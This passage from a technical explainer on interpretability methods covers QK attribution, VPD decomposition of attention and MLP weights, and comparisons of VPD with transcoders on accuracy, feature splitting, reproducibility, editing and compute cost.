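where *W_Q* and *W_K* are the head's query and key matrices. A softmax function turns the scores for all the positions into shares that add up to 1. This is the query-key circuit. To decide what to move, the head applies its value and output matrices to *x′*, multiplies the result by that position's share, and adds it to the stream at the current token:

share × *W_O W_V x′*.

Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs hold each head's attention weights fixed at the values recorded on the prompt. The graphs therefore trace the information each head moved through its value-output circuit, but they don't show why the head attended to those positions.

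For many prompts, the original graph leaves out the interesting part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong direct edge from "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model said "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". For a multiple-choice question whose answer is B, the graph likewise has an edge from the letter "B" but doesn't explain why the model preferred that option.

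### Explaining the attention patterns

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap with a method they call QK attribution. The attention score is linear in *x* and also in *x′*. If we write each vector as a sum of autoencoder latents, a bias and an error, the score becomes a sum over pairs. The term for latent *i* at the current token and latent *j* at the earlier one is

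*aᵢ a′ⱼ* (*dᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dⱼ*)

where *aᵢ* and *a′ⱼ* are the latents' values and *dᵢ* and *dⱼ* their directions. With 100 latents active at each position, there are 10,000 such terms per head, plus those involving biases and errors. The researchers rank the terms by size and read the largest.

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carried each edge. In a transcoder graph, information can pass through a chain of heads between two distant layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. With 16 heads in each of ten layers, any of which can be bypassed, there are about two trillion routes. They avoided this by training autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge can then involve several heads in parallel but not a chain of heads, so its attention part is a sum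 with one term per head. They call these terms head loadings.

This choice gives up one of the main advantages of transcoders, because the edges now pass through the original MLPs. They are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being analyzed. The researchers had tried two alternatives, but reconstruction errors built up across layers and error nodes dominated the graphs.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads seem to combine two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, the researchers scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents at "Sally", but only in the input to the chosen heads' query-key circuits. This left the information available for copying unchanged, but the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence that those latents help direct attention.

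The test also required changing roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, which shows how widely this job is spread. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they clash. They found no clear sign of the more obvious method, in which the model works out a banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to the heads' queries changed the answer to "No". The same heads appear to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

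### What stayed tied to whole heads

Kamath and colleagues split the information entering a head, but leave the head's matrices whole and list contributions separately for each head. If five heads share one function, their lists will contain similar pairs, and a person has to notice the similarity. One head can also have several functions. When the earlier sentence contains "Aunt Mary Sue", latents for "Mary" interact with latents for "the token after Mary", while latents for names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The cross terms are small, so these look like two independent reasons for attending to the same place. The researchers label a head by its role on the current prompt and don't expect it to have only that role on other prompts.

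*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* criticises the method for not finding units that can span heads. This criticism is fair for the version Kamath and colleagues used, but activation methods in general are not limited to single heads. One alternative that Kamath and colleagues set aside was a multi-token transcoder, whose latents pass through weighted combinations of heads.

The method also explains attention scores but not the share of attention each position receives. A position can receive a large share because its own score is high or because competing positions have low scores, and finding the important competitors still takes manual inspection. Error nodes remain a problem too. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attend to an option that carries "correct answer" latents, but error nodes hide much of the computation that identified 1945 as correct.

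### Splitting the query and key matrices

The weights that produce the scores can be split as well. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space in which queries and keys meet into low-rank parts, and finds interpretable ones in large language models. VPD arrives at a split without a special method for attention, because it has already written the query and key matrices as sums of rank-one pieces. For head *h*,

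*W_Qʰ* = Σ_c *u_cʰ v_cᵀ* and *W_Kʰ* = Σ_c′ *u_c′ʰ v_c′ᵀ*

where *c* runs over the query pieces and *c′* over the key pieces. Multiplying the two sums turns the attention score into a sum over pairs of pieces:

score = Σ_c Σ_c′ (*v_c·x*) (*u_cʰ* · *R u_c′ʰ*) (*v_c′·x′*).

The left-hand factor measures how strongly the current token activates the query piece, and the right-hand factor does the same for the key piece at the earlier token. The middle factor couples the two pieces. This model encodes position with *R*, a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. A pair can therefore direct attention to nearby tokens and not to distant ones.

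The read directions *v* carry no *h*, since a piece reads the stream once for all the heads in the layer. Its write vector *u* has 768 entries, 128 for each of the six heads. In this invented example, query pieces A and B read 2 and 1, key pieces C and D read 3 and 1, and the distance is fixed:

| Pair | Coupling in head 1 | Contribution | Coupling in head 2 | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
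| A, C | 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| A, D | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B, D | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Score | | 3 | | 2 |

The pair A, C contributes most of the score in both heads, so it is natural to treat the pair as one computation spread over two heads. The terms in Kamath et al. depend on which latents are active on a prompt, whereas the couplings here are fixed properties of the weights. In both approaches the scores still pass through a softmax, so neither approach's sums explain the competition between positions.

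The VPD paper focuses on the second attention layer of its four-layer model. That layer has 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use, which makes 720 pairs, few enough to plot every coupling at every distance.

### Looking at the previous token

Many language models have a previous-token head, which puts most of its attention on the token just before the current one. In this layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others also put a substantial share there.

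One pair of pieces seems responsible in all of them. The query piece is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%. Both have their largest weights in the main previous-token head and sizeable weights in other heads. Their coupling is strong and positive at short distances in several heads, and weak or negative further back.

Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query pieces had little or no effect. This test alone doesn't isolate the query-key pair, because the query piece also interacts with other keys, so the researchers also subtracted just this pair's term from the attention scores on individual prompts. Attention to recent tokens again collapsed across heads. Together with the couplings, this is strong evidence that one behaviour is distributed over several heads.

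Several heads may attend to the previous token because each moves different information. A head can carry at most 128 dimensions, so several heads could carry more from that token than a single head. The researchers compared the directions that the heads' value-output circuits read and write, and found about as little overlap as between random matrices. This fits the idea, but they describe the evidence as weak.

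The same query piece also takes part in a different behaviour, with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words. This key piece is important on 16% of tokens. Together, the two pieces direct attention to the last boundary in the text, at short range in some heads and long range in others. The behaviour depends on both pieces, so the query piece alone would be a poor candidate for a mechanism.

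### Detecting "it is"

Another pair is much more selective. Its query piece responds to linking verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems", and its key piece responds to "it". When "is" comes after "it", the two produce a high attention score, mostly in one head and partly in a second. The query piece has almost no weight in the other four heads.

The query piece also activates on "is" in "she is", but it is usually not causally important in that case. A query can affect attention only if some key matches it, and this one has strongly matching keys for "it" and "there" but not for "she". This example illustrates why VPD distinguishes a piece's activation from its importance.

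The detector is also fairly crude. It often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A second key piece partly duplicates the detector, responding mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The evidence for this pair comes from its weights, importances and attention scores, and doesn't include a removal test like the one for the previous-token pair.

### Attention layers in sequence

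An induction head needs information from an earlier attention layer because it has to know which token came before each candidate token. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Christensen and colleagues (2025) used SPD to identify induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy induction task, and also applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small. They did not test either result against worst-case removals.

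VPD's graph for closing the bracket in "<u,v" contains a similar sequence. The second attention layer carries information about "<" forward to "v", which appears to help trigger a query specifically for an opening delimiter in the third attention layer. Removing the third layer's output pieces at "v" lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.02 and raises that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer identifies the right kind. The last attention layer matters much less. Removing all its output pieces except an always-active one, which many later pieces depend on, leaves the probability of ">" at 0.498.

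The researchers put this sequence together by hand. VPD's grouping procedure is little help with attention because it compares importances only at the same token position. The query piece for "it is" matters at "is" and its key piece at "it", so the procedure has no basis for grouping them. The two previous-token pieces are both important at almost every token, so they coincide whether or not they interact. The researchers chose these two because they had the largest weights and were important most often, then checked that they interact using the couplings, which are not part of the grouping procedure. For "it is", they found the key piece by looking for strong couplings with the query piece.

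## Accuracy, sparsity and feature splitting measured side by side

Standard transcoders replace only MLP layers, so a comparison with parameter decomposition has to leave attention out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares VPD with per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates one MLP, and with cross-layer transcoders. The transcoder dictionaries had about 4,000 or 32,000 latents. For each method, the researchers replaced all four MLPs of their 67-million-parameter model at once with sparse versions and measured how much this raised the loss. A method does well if the loss rises little while few parts are active.

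### What counts as one part

A per-layer transcoder latent performs a small computation by itself, and its two directions have 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers in total. A VPD subcomponent is a linear piece of one matrix, so computing an MLP's output from its input requires at least one subcomponent in each of the MLP's two matrices, with 3,840 numbers per subcomponent, plus the original neurons between them.

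"Active" also has two meanings here. A latent is active when its value is above zero, and a subcomponent is active when its causal importance is above zero.

No single count is fair to every method, so the researchers used three:

- Active parts per module, where a module is one layer of a transcoder or one weight matrix in VPD.
- Active parts per MLP output. This adds up VPD's two matrices and includes cross-layer latents from earlier layers.
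- The total number of parameters in all the active parts.

The choice makes a big difference. Suppose every module has ten active parts:

| Method | Per module | Per MLP output | Parameters in active parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-layer transcoder | 10 | 10 | 61,440 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 10 | 25 on average | 107,520 |
| VPD | 10 | 20 | 307,200 |

VPD's figure is five times the per-layer transcoder's on the last count and equal to it on the first. But with standard training, VPD had the smallest rise in loss at a given sparsity on all three counts, so its lead doesn't depend on which count is used.

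### Standard and matched training

However, VPD's lead may depend on how each method is trained. Transcoders normally learn to reproduce each MLP's output, whereas VPD learns to preserve the model's final predictions, which is much closer to what the test measures. The researchers acknowledge that this is arguably unfair to the transcoders, so they also tested transcoders trained to preserve the final predictions.

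The per-layer transcoders whose loss jumped when earlier ones had altered their inputs came from this experiment. They had trained on the original network's activations, and a second set, trained on altered ones, had the opposite weakness:

| Method | Rise in loss, original activations | Rise in loss, altered activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
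| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD's overall lead disappears here. The best transcoders beat it on original activations and roughly equal it on altered ones. But each set of transcoders fails badly in the condition it wasn't trained for, while VPD does about equally well in both. The researchers conclude that VPD overfits less to its own training objective, which seems right. They also regard its higher loss in the matched conditions as an expected consequence of faithfulness, but that is an interpretation, since a method could also have a higher loss simply because it is less accurate.

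Transcoders trained one layer at a time were less brittle. They raised the loss by 0.13–0.19 when they replaced a single MLP and by 0.56–0.99 when they replaced all four. VPD still raised the loss by 0.32–0.42 when it replaced a single MLP. It is odd that replacing one MLP raises the loss as much as replacing all four, and that both increases exceed the 0.23 from applying the same rule for keeping subcomponents to the whole decomposed model, including attention. The evaluations presumably differ in some way other than the number of matrices involved.

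### The price of a short account

How accurate VPD is depends on which subcomponents stay in the model. The researchers measured the loss under several masking rules, always leaving out the Δ pieces:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0, at full strength | 2.94 | 11.8% |
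| Importance above 0.1, at full strength | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5, at full strength | 3.02 | 8.0% |

"Pretraining compute recovered" is the share of the original model's training compute that had been used when its loss matched the decomposed version's. The original trained for 100,000 steps, so a score of 9.4% means that the decomposed version predicts text about as well as the original did after 9,400 steps.

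The measure penalizes small increases in loss heavily, because the loss falls very slowly near the end of training. A rise of just 0.01 is equivalent to using 17.6% less compute. The measure also slightly overstates the equivalent compute, because the learning rate is still high partway through a run. A model trained to completion on 9.4% of the compute would probably have a lower loss than the checkpoint used for comparison.

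The 82.4% figure is the least relevant to someone who wants a short and accurate account of the model. It comes from keeping every subcomponent, so it shows that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights, but not how accurate a shorter account would be. Random masks don't give a short account either, because they keep an unneeded subcomponent at half strength on average, so thousands of supposedly irrelevant subcomponents still contribute.

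The short account uses about 205 subcomponents per token. It recovers 9.4% of the training compute if each subcomponent is scaled by its importance, or 11.8% if each stays at full strength. At a loss of 2.99, the probability the model gives the correct next token is about 76% of what it was originally, on a geometric average. The account is still useful, but it misses much of what the model learned in the last nine tenths of its training.

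*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that training directly for a low loss under these masks is easy and gives almost perfect scores, which would remove most of the gap. But it adds that such scores wouldn't mean the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation, since it could reach them by memorising answers, as the lookup table does. The 9.4% figure is therefore partly a result of requiring more from the decomposition than a good score.

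The researchers found only one published figure for comparison. An autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained by Gao and colleagues, recovered 10% when it replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4. VPD gets a similar figure while decomposing every layer, but of a much smaller model. The researchers note that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency, which may not be true.

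### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, feature splitting might replace its latent for dogs with separate latents for poodles, beagles and other breeds. In absorption, the broad latent remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover, like the "begins with S" latent that did not activate on the word "short".

Larger dictionaries tend to make absorption worse. Shi and colleagues describe SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of more than 200 autoencoders in which increasing the dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased absorption for every design except one. The exception, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains nested parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, so the early latents must work without the later ones. On Gemma-2-2B, it cut absorption of first-letter features from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained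 variance by two percentage points. Activation methods can therefore reduce absorption, at least for the features tested.

VPD guards against feature splitting by requiring that unneeded pieces can be kept or removed in any combination. Suppose part of a matrix handles dogs by reading direction *v* and writing direction *u*, so that it equals *u vᵀ*. A transcoder can safely replace its dog latent with ten breed latents, because when the input is a poodle, the other nine are off and add nothing.

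Ten pieces of weights can't each handle one breed in this way. Each would have to produce the full output for its own breed, so each would be close to *u vᵀ* and would respond to every dog. If the masks leave the nine unneeded pieces at half strength, a poodle produces an output 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times the correct size. Giving each piece a tenth of the strength fixes the size, but then every dog requires all ten pieces, so the decomposition is no sparser than before.

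The argument should also cover absorption, because if one piece took over another's job on one word, the output would double whenever both were present. But the argument assumes that training enforces the requirement, and VPD's decomposition fails when the search for bad removals runs long. VPD's frequency loss also pushes towards narrow pieces.

### Does the count stay flat?

To test for feature splitting, the researchers ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 subcomponents of the main decomposition. Although capacity rose eightfold, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. (The figure of 9,972 given earlier uses a different cut-off.) Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. The transcoders used nearly all their latents at both dictionary sizes, so the number in use grew about as fast as the dictionary.

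This is good evidence that VPD doesn't simply use every subcomponent it is given. But the comparison with transcoders isn't quite even, because the smallest VPD run already had 19,456 subcomponents, almost three times as many as it used, while the small transcoders had no unused features. When those transcoders are made larger, the added features may be split from old ones or may be new ones that didn't fit before.

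Training problems can also leave capacity unused. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of the latents in very wide autoencoders stop firing unless training includes measures to prevent it. This probably isn't the main explanation for VPD's result, though, because a training problem would be unlikely to leave almost the same number in use at four different sizes.

The researchers checked for splitting more directly by comparing output directions between small and large versions of each method, counting two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. Of the latents in the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in the large one. For VPD, 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest.

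The 57.0% supports the claim that the transcoders were splitting features. The 2.7% is harder to interpret because VPD's output directions vary a lot between runs, and few subcomponents can have two matches in another run if a typical one has none. When the main decomposition was repeated from different random starts, the best match for a subcomponent's output direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.48.

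These results come from one four-layer model. The researchers report the same pattern in every model they decomposed with VPD or SPD, including toy networks and a smaller language model trained on simple stories. All of these models are small, and a network with a few thousand mechanisms may be easy to cover completely. It is unknown whether the count would level off in a model with millions of mechanisms.

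### Reproducibility and coherence

If a method finds a network's real parts, one might expect it to find the same ones each time. The researchers compared runs from different random starts by taking each part's best match in the other run and averaging the cosine similarities:

| Method | Average best match |
| --- | --- |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
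| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |

Transcoders trained in the usual way are clearly more reproducible than VPD. VPD does better than transcoders trained on the final predictions when single directions are compared. It also does much better than its random starting point, where single directions score about 0.13 and whole subcomponents 0.01. Whole subcomponents score lower because both of their directions have to match.

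The researchers aren't sure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. The identity map showed that this can happen, so we can't treat a particular list of 9,972 subcomponents as the only correct list of the model's parts.

The researchers used intruder detection to measure how coherent the parts look. A language model sees several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and must pick out the one that doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. When the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer and better than those trained on the final predictions. With the small values included, it scored much worse. Ignoring them is reasonable, since doing so raises the loss by only 0.01, according to the table of losses.

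For VPD, though, the test looks at where the causal importance network marks a subcomponent as needed. That network can use the whole text, whereas a transcoder latent's activation depends on a single dot product. Some of the coherence in VPD's examples may therefore come from the causal importance network rather than from what the subcomponents respond to.

### Editing emoticons by hand

A good decomposition of the weights should let us change a model's behaviour by changing the right piece. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes an attempt to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by predicting "o" after an opening such as ":" or "=". These characters have many other uses, so the edit had to change the model's prediction only in emoticons.

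They found six subcomponents in the third MLP's output matrix that respond to the start of an emoticon, and picked one to edit. They left the direction it reads unchanged and replaced the direction it writes with the one that most directly raises the score of "o", so they had to choose the edit's strength but didn't have to train it.

For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, small low-rank additions to the same matrix, on either 10 or 947 examples. The adapters learned to predict "o" in the right places while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible. The researchers then compared how much each method disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and text in general:

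| Adapter | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on 10 examples | Adapter better | Manual edit better |
| Trained on 947 examples | Adapter better | Adapter better |

The manual edit outperformed the adapter in only one of the four comparisons. Even in that one, the adapter had been trained almost entirely on text close to emoticons. The researchers call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They also say this was the first editing technique they tried, and that a better one might avoid disturbing the layer between the edit and the output.

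They suggest that such edits could be useful when labelled examples are hard to get. The experiment doesn't quite test this, because VPD found the emoticons for both methods. The adapters were trained on examples where the chosen subcomponent was causally important. The manual edit does make the change easier to explain, because we can say exactly which direction triggers it and what it writes.

### Scale and cost

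VPD's largest published test is on a model with 67 million parameters. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a deployed commercial model. Shi and colleagues list other activation dictionaries for large models: one for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were live, and Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They say parameter decomposition has been applied only to models one to three orders of magnitude smaller than the Gemma 2 models.

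Training large dictionaries also takes a lot of compute. Gemma Scope used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. But VPD uses a lot of compute relative to the model it explains. Its training run covered about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the language model had trained on. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so the causal importance network, which is eight times the size of the language model, alone took about twice as much compute as training the language model. The repeated runs with masked weights and the search for bad removals add to that. Nobody has shown how the ratio of VPD compute to language model training compute changes with model size, though the researchers expect larger models to need larger importance networks.

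### Who has checked the results

The team that developed VPD also trained the transcoders they compared it with. They report results unfavourable to VPD, including the adapters' wins and the transcoders' better reproducibility. But they trained each transcoder on only 500 million tokens, about a twenty-sixth of VPD's total, and used the same learning rate for all of them, whereas VPD went through many rounds of tuning. More training might improve the transcoders, or they might already have levelled off.

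Earlier comparisons of transcoders and autoencoders gave conflicting results, which is a reason for caution. According to Shi and colleagues, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat autoencoders, while the Gemma Scope team found transcoders strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Both teams named differences in tuning as a possible explanation.

A September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues describes parameter decomposition as "unaudited by third parties". A follow-up by Mayner, *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, uses the released decompositions and tests how best to group subcomponents into components. But Goodfire, the company behind VPD, hosts the follow-up, and it doesn't compare VPD with transcoders. On 20 decompositions of toy networks, grouping subcomponents that are important at the same time scored 0.99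 for agreement with the known mechanisms, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On a separate benchmark of 27 constructed decompositions, the same rule did no better than chance.

Mayner also divided the subcomponents of the 67-million-parameter model into 1,024 groups. Grouping by shared importance preserved the model's predictions better than two gradient-based alternatives. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", switching everything off lowered the log-probability of "her". The groups selected using shared importance restored 99.9% of that loss, while those from the alternatives restored almost none. This supports the basis of VPD's grouping procedure. However, the test switches off everything outside the selected groups together, as did the simple masking that made six subcomponents look sufficient for "her" in the princess prompt.
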